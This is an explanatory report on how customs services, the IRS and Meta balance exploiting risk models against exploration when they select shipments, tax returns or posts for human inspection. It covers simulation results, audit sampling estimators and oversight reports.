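The last step uses an algorithm called k-means++ seeding to select a varied set of shipments. It picks one shipment, then picks each further one with a probability that grows with its distance from the nearest shipment already chosen. Two similar shipments of shoes have embeddings close together, so after choosing one, the algorithm is unlikely to choose the other. Short embeddings all lie near zero, and therefore near each other, so the algorithm seldom picks them.

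Kim and colleagues set the minimum of u at 0.1 so that every shipment would keep some chance of selection, even when DATE is overconfident. In practice the chance can be tiny, because a shipment with a score of 0.001 has an embedding about 5,000 times shorter than it would have with a score of 0.5. If importers find a kind of fraud that DATE confidently passes, as the marketplace's model passed the recalled charger, bATE will rarely select those shipments for inspection.

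The gATE version adds a safeguard by checking what share of the revenue DATE would have captured in the latest four weeks of validation data. If the share is above a threshold, bATE chooses the exploratory inspections. Otherwise, gATE picks them at random. The reasoning is that importers may work out how the model selects shipments, and that a failing model's uncertainty estimates are not very reliable. But in normal operation the validation labels would come only from inspected shipments. A model could do well on those while missing a new kind of fraud entirely, and gATE would then keep using bATE.

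### The simulation in three countries

To test the selectors, Kim and colleagues needed to know what officers would have found in the shipments that a selector skipped, so they used records from three African countries that had inspected almost every shipment. The datasets for these countries, which the paper calls M, N and T, covered four to five years and held 0.42 million, 1.93 million and 4.17 million imports, with average fraud rates of 1.6%, 4.1% and 8.2%, respectively.

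The simulation revealed a label only when the selector chose the item. It started with a month of labelled data, and each week the selector chose items and retrained on the results. The inspection rate fell from 100% by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%, where it stayed. The table gives the extra duty collected as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections, as a 13-week moving average.

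| Selector | M | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATE only | 0.596 | 0.832 | 0.156 |
| 90% DATE, 10% random | 0.615 | 0.840 | 0.567 |
| 90% DATE, 10% bATE | 0.613 | 0.846 | 0.576 |
| 90% DATE, 10% gATE | 0.608 | 0.837 | 0.575 |
| Random only | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| bATE only | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.495 |
| gATE only | 0.282 | 0.521 | 0.258 |

In country T, pure exploitation did little better than choosing shipments at random. Trade there was changing. For one group of goods, two countries supplied most of the imports in 2015, but a third was the main source from 2017. DATE kept selecting familiar importers and inspected goods from only 1,392 of them over the whole simulation, while the hybrid's exploratory inspections alone covered 8,744 importers.

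Fewer than 6% of those exploratory inspections found fraud, but they were valuable because DATE learned from the labels. The hybrid's exploitation part chose about 217,000 items that the pure strategy never inspected, and 36% of them were fraudulent. The pure strategy inspected about 255,000 items that the hybrid did not, and only 6% of those were fraudulent. This is lower than the country's average fraud rate, so random selection would have done better.

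One importer in country T had declared 59 shipments since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and none had been inspected in the simulation. In August 2017 an exploratory inspection found a fraud worth $71 in extra duty on a $478 item. The retrained model then began to rate the importer as suspicious, and the following April it detected a fraud worth $2,387. There were 1,652 importers with a similar pattern, and the pure strategy selected only 74 of them for inspection.

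In M and N, the hybrid gained 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points over DATE alone. These gains are too small to show that exploration helped there, and some hybrids had slightly lower hit rates than DATE. Still, the results suggest that devoting a tenth of inspections to exploration is a worthwhile safeguard, since it did almost no harm to performance in two countries and prevented a collapse in the third.

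### Why random choice did almost as well

Inside the hybrid, bATE collected only 1.6% more revenue than random choice in country T, and slightly less in M. Used alone, it collected four to five times as much as random choice in all three countries. But that comparison is weak evidence about learning, because random choice never uses the model. A service that opens a random 10% of shipments will collect about 10% of the duty however good its model becomes. bATE favours shipments with high predicted duty, so it collects revenue directly.

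A better explanation for the small difference is that the exploratory inspections only have to find one fraud by an unfamiliar importer. Country T had about 16,000 imports a week, so a tenth of the inspections came to roughly 160 random items a week. With a fraud rate of 8%, these would include around a dozen frauds, many of them from unfamiliar importers. DATE can then use the other 90% of the budget to select more of those importers' shipments.

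The inspection rate probably matters too. In country M only 1.6% of imports were fraudulent, so at a 10% inspection rate, 84% of the shipments inspected would be honest even with a perfect selector. DATE was therefore already collecting labels for many doubtful cases, which would explain why exploration added so little there. A service that inspects only 1% of shipments would not have these spare inspections, and the simulation did not test that rate on real data.

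Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with a simple exploration method. Random choice has a further advantage that the revenue figures don't measure. Because its selection probabilities are known, the same 160 weekly inspections would estimate the fraud rate among the shipments that DATE passes to within about 4 percentage points in one week, or 1.2 points over a quarter. The shipments that bATE picks can't provide such an estimate without a complicated correction, because each choice depends on the ones before it.

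### When the complete labels disappear

The simulation was possible because the three countries inspected nearly all shipments, but they plan to inspect less. *GraphFC* (2023), which trains a customs model on both inspected and uninspected declarations, reports that inspection rates above 90% are rare. Once a country reduces its rate, nobody can calculate the attainable revenue used as the benchmark in the table. Officers in country T would have seen their hit rate fall, but without random inspections they could not have told whether importers had become more honest or the model was selecting the wrong shipments.

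The records also come from importers who expected an inspection every time. If customs opened only a tenth of shipments, some importers would presumably cheat more, or send small test consignments to learn what gets through. A replay of old declarations cannot include these reactions. Country N's records match the Nigerian ones in period and number of imports, so the corrected values may have raised its scores as well.

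### Learning how much to explore

The best amount of exploration varied widely. After 120 weeks, the hybrid did best with 1% exploration in country M and 30% in country T. A customs service cannot know its own best share in advance, so Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, tried to learn it. Their method, ADAPT, combines a drift score with a bandit whose options are 21 exploration shares: 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Each week it does the following:

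1. It compares the new declarations with those of the previous four weeks. The drift score is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of data points into the other, divided by an upper bound so that it lies between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps only the shares within 0.25 of the score. For a score of 0.30, these run from 5% to 55%.
3. It picks one of the remaining shares at random, favouring those with higher weights.
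4. After the inspections, it compares the week's hit rate with a weighted average that counts recent weeks more heavily. It then multiplies the chosen share's weight by exp(ηR/q), where R is the relative improvement, q the probability of having chosen that share, and η a learning rate. Dividing by q compensates for shares that it seldom tries.

The researchers added a fourth country, C, and used a standard decision-tree model in place of DATE, with random exploration. They inspected 10% of imports, or 2% in country M. The revenue shares in the last year of the simulation were:

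| Method | T | C | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 0.090 | 0.274 | 0.929 | 0.765 |
| Bandit alone | 0.471 | 0.239 | 0.665 | 0.495 |
| Drift score alone | 0.544 | 0.334 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| ADAPT | 0.544 | 0.335 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
| Best fixed share, known only afterwards | 0.613 | 0.355 | 0.929 | 0.765 |

ADAPT prevented the collapse in country T and helped in C, but in M it lost 12 percentage points of revenue to unnecessary exploration. The bandit clearly improved on the drift score only in M. In country T, a service that used the best fixed share, 10% of inspections, would have collected more than ADAPT did.

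The bandit's reward partly explains its weakness. Exploration lowers this week's hit rate but raises it in later weeks, after retraining. The bandit attributes the drop to the share that caused it, but attributes the later gain to whichever share it is using by then. A longer-term reward, as in reinforcement learning, would avoid this. A simpler cause may also be a sign error in the paper's pseudocode, which lowers the weight of a successful share, whereas the paper's equation raises it. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the bandit was learning to avoid successful shares.

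Like any monitor that doesn't use labels, the drift score would miss a new way of cheating that left the declarations looking the same. There is also no strong reason why a score of 0.3 should mean 30% exploration.

### Learning which selection rule to use

A bandit can also choose among selection rules. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, gave a bandit five rules to choose from, including random choice and picking the most suspicious case. The algorithm multiplied a rule's probability of use by 1.2 when the rule found a fraud and by 0.8 when it found nothing. Fixed limits kept every rule available. On three public datasets, the bandit and always picking the most suspicious case performed about equally well, and both beat standard active learning.

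Marfaing and Garcia argue that European law requires a person to confirm each fraud before any sanction, so a fraud team should maximise the frauds it finds and need not worry about its classifier's accuracy elsewhere. But the classifier still determines which cases the person sees. Their datasets were also fixed, so they could not show what happens when fraudsters change their methods.

Research on payment fraud has produced similar results. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a credit-card study in which selecting the transactions most likely to be fraudulent also improved the model most. A plausible reason is that fraud is rare. In the credit-card dataset that Marfaing and Garcia used, 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, so 600 random checks would find about one fraud, compared with nearly 50 in country T. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life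 Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a compromise similar to the customs hybrid, with investigators using part of the labelling budget to check random or uncertain transactions.

Bandits can also abandon exploration too soon. Zeng, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Ensemble Active Learning by Contextual Bandits for AI Incubation in Manufacturing*, combine several exploration and exploitation rules by weighted vote, and reward a label if the model would have got that case wrong. With a standard bandit algorithm, exploration rules often picked easy cases early and lost so much weight that they no longer influenced the vote. The researchers therefore track the weights on a control chart, a factory quality-control tool, and temporarily reverse them when one drifts too far.

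*Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* applies a bandit to groups of transactions with similar expected rewards. The bandit earned more than commonly used offline models, particularly when simulated fraudsters changed their behaviour to avoid detection.

### Which strategies learn the true pattern

Statisticians call a selection strategy consistent if its estimates approach the true fraud pattern as inspections accumulate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker examined this property for insurance claims in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025). They assume that the probability of fraud depends on a weighted sum of a claim's features, with fixed weights θ that the insurer must learn.

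The first result is that if the insurer chooses claims using only past observations, it can update its estimates with the usual formulas, as if it had picked the claims at random. However, the chosen claims may provide too little information for those estimates.

In the simulation, each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and both true weights were 1. The strategy of always investigating the most suspicious claim chose (1, 1) every time. Investigating such claims reveals only that the two weights sum to 2. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the data equally well, and the simulation's starting assumptions lead to roughly those values. The estimated fraud probability for a claim of (1, 0) would then be 82% instead of the true 73%, and investigating more (1, 1) claims would never correct the error.

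The proposed alternative selects claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. Over 1,000 investigations, it settled on the true weights. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, a general condition for this: the average of the matrices XXᵀ, where X is the list of features of an investigated claim, must approach a fixed matrix that has an inverse, which means that the chosen claims must vary in every direction. A selector that makes a tenth of its inspections at random should also meet this condition, because the random cases supply the variation.

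Proportional selection could make customs inspections much less likely to find fraud. Suppose that 160 of a week's 16,000 shipments have a 90% chance of fraud and the rest have a 2% chance. The suspicious group would receive only 31% of inspections, and the average hit rate would be about 30%, compared with 90% if the service inspected only those 160. A hybrid lets the service directly choose what share of inspections to use for exploration.

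Revelas and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, a bandit method that draws a plausible fraud rate for each group of claims and investigates the group with the highest draw. It learned high fraud rates quickly but low ones poorly, because it seldom returned to groups that seemed to have little fraud. All of these results assume that the fraud pattern never changes. If the pattern drifted, a customs service would have to keep exploring even after learning it correctly.

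### Live use up to 2026

Many customs offices already inspect a small random sample of shipments to learn about new frauds, according to Kim and colleagues. There is less evidence on the learned selectors. On 2 March 2020, the WCO launched a pilot in Nigeria to compare results at Tin Can Island port, where the new algorithms would analyse imports, with results at Onne port, which would use traditional methods (WCO, 2020). Differences between the ports make it hard to isolate the effect of the algorithms.

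The DATE paper describes a plan for a more gradual test at the two ports. The researchers would first check predictions against the results after officers had inspected, then show officers the predictions before they inspected, and only then reduce inspections. In May 2020 the WCO released DATE as open-source software and reported that the pilot was under way (WCO, 2020). Kim and colleagues later wrote that, while piloting DATE, they had discovered that drift could be "fatal to the model performance" in live use. Neither their paper nor the WCO's announcements give figures for the frauds found or the duty collected.

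The WCO (2023) was still presenting DATE to customs services three years later. *Higher Precision, Faster Deployment* (2025) reports that a version called LITE DATE caught 79.9% of frauds in a benchmark with a precision of 20.8%, so about four in five of the shipments it flagged were legitimate. The evidence for the hybrid selector and ADAPT comes from simulations.

*FraudFox* (2026) describes an adaptive system in use at an online retailer. The system continually adjusts how much weight it gives to different fraud indicators, discounting older evidence, and prepares solutions in advance for different numbers of investigators. The retailer's losses fell visibly after the system was introduced, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Retailers can at least make that comparison, because cardholders dispute charges that nobody investigated, whereas an undervalued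 import that passes uninspected usually prompts no complaint.

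## US tax audits: finding evasion while measuring it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits tax returns to collect under-reported tax and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. A customs service that opens only suspicious shipments cannot estimate how much fraud it misses, but the IRS must estimate what it misses, and congressional committees use that figure when they discuss changes to tax law. The IRS projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

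### Two kinds of audit

The IRS estimates under-reporting by individuals from the random audits of its National Research Program (NRP). It sorts returns into groups by income, credits claimed and type of business, then picks returns at random within each group. Examiners check nearly every line. Its other audits, which it calls operational, cover only specific issues and target returns that seem likely to produce revenue.

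*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS used the results of its two kinds of audit. The NRP covered about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS used its results to estimate the tax gap and to train the formula that scores returns for many operational audits. It did not use the results of operational audits for either purpose.

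Random audits take up examiners' time and burden honest people. From 2006 to 2014, between 47% and 56% of NRP audits changed nothing. Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS staff, studied whether a single set of audits could both collect money and measure evasion.

### Weighting each audit by its selection probability

Suppose a town has 1,000 tax returns, and a model marks 100 of them as risky. The tax office can do 20 audits and uses most of them on the risky group, choosing returns at random within each group.

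| | Risky returns | Other returns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of returns | 100 | 900 |
| Average unpaid tax | $5,000 | $200 |
| Audits | 16 | 4 |
| Chance of an audit | 16% | 0.44% |
| Returns that each audit represents | 6.25 | 225 |

The true average is $680 of unpaid tax per return. The average over the 20 audits is $4,040, because 80% of the audits are in a tenth of the town where unpaid tax is higher. Multiplying $4,040 by the town's 1,000 returns would overstate total evasion about sixfold.

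Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each audit result by the return's probability of selection. The 16 risky audits then represent 100 returns and $500,000 of unpaid tax. The other four represent 900 returns and $180,000. The total is $680,000, or $680 per return. This works because a return with a 16% chance of selection appears in 16% of possible samples and counts 6.25 times when it appears, so on average it counts once. The method cannot account for returns that have no chance of selection.

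Targeting risky returns makes the estimate less stable. Suppose every risky return hides exactly $5,000, while 18 of the other 900 hide $10,000 each and the rest are honest. Four audits among the 900 will find no evasion 92% of the time, and the estimate will then be $500. If they find one evader, it will be $2,750. Over many repetitions the estimates average $680, the true figure, but their standard deviation is about $630, compared with $430 for 20 audits spread at random over the whole town. However, the random audits would collect only about $13,600, while the targeted ones would collect $80,800.

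NRP results must be weighted because the program deliberately audits some groups at higher rates than others. In the 2014 sample, the average correction was $5,024 per audited return, but the weighted average for all taxpayers was $1,218.

### Adaptive Bin Sampling, step by step

Adaptive Bin Sampling, the method that Henderson and colleagues propose, favours promising returns but keeps every return's selection probability known and above zero. Each year it does the following:

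1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much tax an audit of each return would add. The model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it uses 500 figures from the return.
2. The returns with the highest predictions go straight to audit. In the best settings, these used 80% of the budget.
3. The algorithm turns every remaining prediction into a score. In one version the score is exp(αr), where r is the prediction rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
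4. It groups returns with similar scores into bins. Each bin must hold at least as many returns as there are audits left, so that no bin can run out.
5. It gives each bin a probability π proportional to the bin's average score.
6. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin with those probabilities and then picks a return at random from that bin.
7. Once the results arrive, it calculates the weighted estimate and retrains the model on all the audits so far.

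If m audits remain after step 2, a return in a bin of N returns has a selection probability of p = mπ/N. The estimated average for a population of M returns is

(1/M) · [sum of r* over the top returns + sum of r*/p over the sampled returns]

where r* is the amount that the audit actually found. The top returns have a weight of 1, because their selection was certain. (On NRP data, the formula also includes the programme's own weights.)

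The parameter α controls how strongly the random audits favour high predictions. Take 5,000 returns and 100 audits, of which 80 go to the top predictions and 20 to three bins. With the bins held fixed, two values of α give:

| Bin | Returns | Typical r | Expected audits, α = 1 | Weight, α = 1 | Expected audits, α = 5 | Weight, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 870 | 0.5 | 7,700 |
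| Middle | 800 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 130 | 2.3 | 340 |
| High | 120 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 13 | 17.2 | 7 |

Raising α to 5 moves most of the random audits to the high bin, which should bring in more money. But in about six years out of ten nobody in the low bin gets an audit, and when somebody does, the result counts heavily in the estimate. A $1,000 error on one such return raises the estimated average for the whole population by about $1,540, compared with $175 when α is 1.

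Another setting limits this by giving each bin a minimum probability. With a minimum of 5%, the low bin would get one audit a year on average, and the largest weight would fall from 7,700 to 4,000.

### Nine years of audits, replayed

The researchers compared the method with three alternatives. Greedy selection audits only the returns with the highest predictions. Epsilon-greedy selection picks 10% of audits at random, much like the customs hybrid. The third adds an upper-confidence-bound bonus to returns on which the forest's trees disagree.

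Greedy and upper-confidence-bound selection give most returns no chance of an audit in a given year, so weighting cannot correct their estimates. The researchers instead averaged the model's predictions over all returns. For epsilon-greedy selection, they tried both this method and a simple estimate from the random audits alone.

The researchers tested the selection methods on NRP audits from 2006 to 2014. Examiners had audited every return in that sample, so the researchers knew what each method would have found. Each year, a method could choose 600 of about 11,000 returns. Results arrived after a delay, so every method chose returns at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the test 20 times on different subsets of the data.

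In the table, bias is the average error of the yearly estimates, and typical error is their root-mean-square error, which also includes random variation. Both are percentages of the true average. An audit counts as "no change" if it found less than $200.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Typical error | No-change audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4m | 15.3% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
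| Adaptive bins, more reward | $41.5m | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits | $41.3m | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, less variance | $40.5m | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

The targeted methods all found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences between them were within the range of chance. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore cost little or no revenue. It also beat the obvious unbiased alternative, because epsilon-greedy had only 60 random audits a year to estimate from. (The 4.3% bias in that row is an accident of small numbers, since the method is unbiased in theory.)

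It is less clear whether the method gives the best estimate. In any one year, its estimate was typically further from the truth than the biased estimate from greedy selection, and much further than the model-based estimate from epsilon-greedy. It may be better over several years, because random errors shrink as audits accumulate, while bias may not. If errors in different years are independent, averaging three years would reduce its error from 26.8% to about 15%, while the greedy method would still have its 16% bias.

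The epsilon-greedy model would still be closer even then. But the researchers could measure its 6% bias only because they had an audit of every return. In live use, nobody would know the bias or notice if it grew. Statisticians can, however, calculate the weighted estimate's margin of error from the audits themselves. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses unless they are guaranteed to be unbiased. They suggest a model might help steady the weighted estimate, which currently uses only one year's audits. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar principle when they use a few human labels to correct a model's estimate.

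Greedy selection did surprisingly well here, given that it collapsed in one of the customs simulations. This is probably because the tax model's predictions were so poor that it explored by accident. Many of the returns it chose turned out to be no different from those in a random sample. The researchers warn that deliberate exploration might be necessary with a larger population and budget.

Several simplifications limit how well the revenue figures apply to the IRS. The researchers capped the largest 1% of corrections, treated every audit as equally expensive and left out deterrence, the effect of possible audits on taxpayers' honesty. They also drew 600 returns from a pool of about 11,000, while the IRS chooses from more than 140 million.

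### Which taxpayers each method selects

Methods that found more tax generally selected people with higher incomes. Greedy and upper-confidence-bound selection chose more taxpayers with incomes above $1 million. The better methods also picked many people who reported less than $200,000 of income but more than $200,000 on a business or farm tax form.

Upper-confidence-bound selection shifted audits furthest towards high-income taxpayers but collected no more than greedy selection. The model's errors were larger for some kinds of return than for others, and the trees' predictions for rich taxpayers may differ simply because the amounts vary so much. More audits would not remove this uncertainty, so the uncertainty bonus can keep directing audits to the same group for little benefit.

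Choosing a method therefore also means choosing who bears the burden of audits. Henderson and colleagues leave that decision to the IRS and the Treasury. They add that the IRS was using this line of research to improve how it selects returns to audit, but would not use any model from the paper directly in audits.

### Evasion that examiners miss

Weighting corrects for how the IRS selects returns to audit, but not for what examiners miss. For 2014 to 2016, NRP audits pointed to $145 billion a year of under-reported individual income tax. The official estimate was $278 billion because the IRS added an allowance for evasion that its examiners had not detected.

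To calculate the allowance, statisticians compare examiners who audit similar returns and estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. For income from one-person businesses, this raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion. The adjusted estimate can still be too low, because it misses any scheme that no examiner can find. It can also be too high if some examiners wrongly report evasion, because the adjustment can spread their mistake to other audits.

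In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million alongside the examiners who normally conduct NRP audits. The two groups generally identified different issues. The labels from ordinary NRP audits were therefore incomplete, and a model trained on them would learn to detect the evasion that ordinary examiners know how to find.

GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why so much evasion goes undetected. Staff who supervised the examiners had not heard of the adjustment. The IRS agreed to look into the causes, and in July 2025 it reported that it was developing a new method for the tax gap estimates due in summer 2026.

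### Smaller samples and undocumented models

While researchers were working on combined designs, the IRS was cutting its random audits. Its National Research Program (NRP) covered about 45,000 returns for 2001, about 14,000 a year by 2015 and 4,000 from 2017. The agency attributed the latest reduction to declining resources.

For tax year 2019 it began choosing some NRP returns with machine-learning models, in two samples:

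- AI Sample 1 has 1,500 returns. The models group returns by how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of evasion, and the IRS picks at random within each group. Every return has some chance of selection.
- AI Sample 2 has 2,500 returns, chosen from the rest for their likelihood of a large tax change.

Like Adaptive Bin Sampling, this mixes random selection with a search for large amounts. The IRS drew its traditional sample alongside the new ones for 2019, then stopped.

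Better targeting does not fully make up for a smaller sample. Other things being equal, a random sample of 1,500 has a margin of error about three times as wide as one of 14,000. Estimates for particular groups lose the most precision. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, but the new design has included fewer than 500 a year.

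The IRS hopes to fill such gaps with results from operational audits. These would supply many more labels, but inverse-probability weighting requires each return's chance of selection, and nobody can calculate that exactly when human judgement influences which returns are audited.

GAO found that no set of IRS documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the sampling models. The documents listed design options without recording which ones the agency had chosen. They included no schedule for updates and no finished procedure for checking a new version. They also included an instruction to split the data before running the models, but no method for doing so. An analyst who split the data differently could therefore draw a different kind of sample without realising it, and a change in measured evasion might come from the method rather than from taxpayers.

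The agency also had no written plan for judging whether the new sampling worked. Officials said that it was a pilot, that the pandemic had disrupted the work and that they wanted to see the 2019 results first. But the IRS had already decided to use the new method for current and future samples, though it kept the ability to return to the old one.

The IRS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations. In a written reply that Accounting Today quoted, it accepted that there is "always room for improving existing technical documentation". According to GAO's later review, by August 2025 the IRS had completed three, covering the models' design choices, instructions for running the models and reasons for updating them. It had also written an evaluation plan, though part of it was unfinished. It had put work on a procedure for validating the models on hold because of competing priorities.

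### Models that do not learn from audits

The IRS also uses models to choose operational audits and the issues that examiners check. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (May 2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that these models did not always use audit results.

One IRS model examines individual returns that the agency's older scoring formula has already selected. It learns how the lines on a return usually relate, predicts the value each line should have and flags the three issues with the highest risk. Examiners can ignore these suggestions or add their own. A model for medium-sized companies works similarly, and another looks for outliers among large partnerships.

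Such models need no labels, but they detect unusual reporting, which is not the same as evasion. If most owners of a certain kind of business hid a third of their cash sales, the model would learn the reduced figure as normal, and an honest owner might look like an outlier. Audit results could expose this mistake, but only if some audits covered returns that the model classifies as normal.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS use completed audits to refine the models. The model should stop suggesting issues that repeatedly turn out not to be errors, and learn to flag the errors that examiners keep finding without its help. Timing is an obstacle, because the model's last run for tax year 2021 was in February 2023, only four months after the earliest audits of those returns could begin. But results from one tax year could still improve the model for a later one.

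The experiment by Henderson and colleagues supports the recommendation. Their model found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less tax over the nine years when they trained it only on the random audits than when they included the targeted ones. But they caution that adding targeted audits can worsen a model's biases unless analysts correct for how the IRS chose those audits.

The inspector general also found that the IRS had tested its models before introducing them but had no adequate process for checking whether they then outperformed the methods they replaced. The division responsible for the company model had no specific data on audit results. The first 82 partnership audits were still open.

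A pilot of another model, which would select individual returns, suggested that it would bring in more tax per hour of work but also lead to more audits that changed nothing. One measure of success is therefore not enough, because a few large assessments can outweigh many fruitless audits in the revenue figures without benefiting the people who went through those audits. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

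The agency agreed with all three of the inspector general's recommendations. It promised procedures for using audit results and monitoring performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. The third recommendation was to combine several algorithms, and the agency said it had already done so where appropriate.

### Fewer staff and fewer labels

Staffing soon became the larger problem. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the cuts in the IRS workforce. The cuts also removed people who built and supervised the models. In March 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full time or part time, about 10% of its staff. The team that oversees the agency's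 use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its members and suspended its quality checks on the internal list of AI systems.

That list matters because a model built for one purpose can be used for others. The IRS had built a system to select returns for research audits, and two other divisions were using it to select returns for enforcement audits. The list had a single entry for all three uses. GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency would weigh the risks and benefits of each use. IRS officials disagreed because they considered the goals similar. However, a selection rule that works well for collecting tax can work poorly for measuring evasion, and vice versa, which supports GAO's view.

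The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it still needed, and a hiring freeze prevented it from replacing most of the people it had lost. It agreed with all eight of the report's recommendations, including one to identify the missing skills and plan its AI workforce. In the meantime, it was relying on training for existing employees.

Officials also expected the loss of enforcement staff to reduce the number of audits, and therefore the number of labels. When a new tax law changes how people fill in their returns, the IRS may have too few audit results to retrain its models reliably. One official said the IRS might not use a model for ranking returns at all, because there might be nobody left to carry out the audits.

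## Meta's content review: a bandit that ranks posts for human reviewers

A social network cannot take back the views that a harmful post has already had, so Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to choose quickly which posts its reviewers will read. In December 2021, about 15,000 people were reviewing more than 2 million items a day for the company, while users shared billions. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the bandit that ranked posts for review before Meta began handing reviews to language models.

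### Making risk scores comparable

Teams at Meta had built risk models for particular violations, such as hate speech or nudity. Some were trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others were simple rules that searched for certain phrases. Software removed posts that clearly broke Meta's rules and flagged other suspicious posts for human review.

At first Meta gave each type of violation a fixed share of the reviewers, so it could not adapt when one type surged. It then switched to a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which scored all types together. WPIE was more accurate overall but less precise on particular violations than the specialised models, and it explored new violations too little. The bandit used the specialised models again and learned how much weight to give each one's scores.

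A score of 0.8 may be a strong warning from one model and mean very little from another. The bandit therefore converts every score into a predicted severity, on a scale where a harmless post has 0 and terrorist content ranks near the top:

1. It divides each model's range of scores into bins and gives each bin its own multiplier, β. The predicted severity is β times the score. Because the multiplier changes from bin to bin, the conversion is piecewise linear, and a score of 0.9 can mean far more than one of 0.8.
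2. It estimates each multiplier from posts that people have reviewed, as β = Σxy / Σx², where x is a post's score and y the severity that the reviewer recorded.
3. It adds an upper-confidence bonus to the multiplier, u = σ√(ln(1/δ) / Σx²). Here σ measures how widely the reviewers' answers vary around the prediction, and δ is a small fixed probability. The fewer labels a bin has, the larger its bonus.
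4. It calculates (β + u)x for every model and gives the post the highest result.

Taking the maximum makes the ranking easy to explain, because engineers can point to the one model whose score set a post's position. The drawback is that a post that two models score as moderately suspicious ranks no higher than it would if only one did.

### One post, three models

Suppose someone posts a football photograph with a mocking caption and a row of emojis. Hate speech has a severity of 5, nudity 3, and δ is 0.05. Three models score the post:

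| Risk model | Score | Reviewed posts with the same score | Share in violation | Predicted severity | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.80 | 1,000 | 40% | 2.00 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Nudity | 0.95 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| New emoji rule | 1.00 | 10 | 30% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

The nudity model gives a higher raw score than the hate-speech model, but its warnings have usually been wrong, so calibration reduces its score to almost nothing. The emoji rule predicts a lower severity than the hate-speech model, but it still determines the post's rank, at 2.75, because reviewers have checked only ten of its warnings. If they check 100 and find violations in 10%, its total falls to 0.76 and the hate-speech model again determines the rank, at 2.13.

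Meta had a real case like this in 2021, when users posted racist comments about black players after the final of the European football championship. The comments used emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so staff wrote a rule that detected the emojis alongside talk of football and combined it with an analysis of the comment's tone. The bandit could use the new rule immediately, learn from reviews how reliable it was, and give it less weight once the trend had passed.

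The bandit updates its multipliers every five minutes. It adds new reviews to running totals of xy and x² for each bin, so it does not have to reread the whole history. Each label's weight is γ raised to the number of hours since the post arrived, so older labels count less. If γ were 0.99, a label on a day-old post would have 79% of full weight, and one on a week-old post 18%.

This discounting also renews exploration. If a model's posts got no reviews for a week, its total of x² would shrink to 18% of its earlier value and its bonus would grow to about 2.3 times its earlier size. That could be enough to send some of its posts to reviewers again.

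### Integrity value and the order of the queue

Severity alone would put a vile comment that nobody reads level with one that millions are about to see. Meta's measure of what a review achieves, integrity value, therefore includes the audience:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The view forecasts come from a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely, as when one share of a post leads to others. The constant raises the rank of severe posts with small audiences. Without it, a post forecast to get 50,000 more views and with a severity of 2 has a value of 100,000, while a post forecast to get 200 more views and with a severity of 100 has a value of 20,000. With a constant of 1,000, the values are 102,000 and 120,000, so the more severe post ranks higher.

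Meta orders the queue by how fast each post's integrity value is changing, rather than by the value itself, because some posts can wait. Suppose two posts both have a severity of 2. The first is predicted to get 60,000 more views, spread evenly over a week, and the second 20,000, nearly all in the next two hours. If review is delayed by an hour, the first post gets about 360 views in that time and the second about 10,000. The idea comes from the cµ rule in queueing theory, in which c is the cost of keeping a job waiting and µ is the speed at which staff can finish it.

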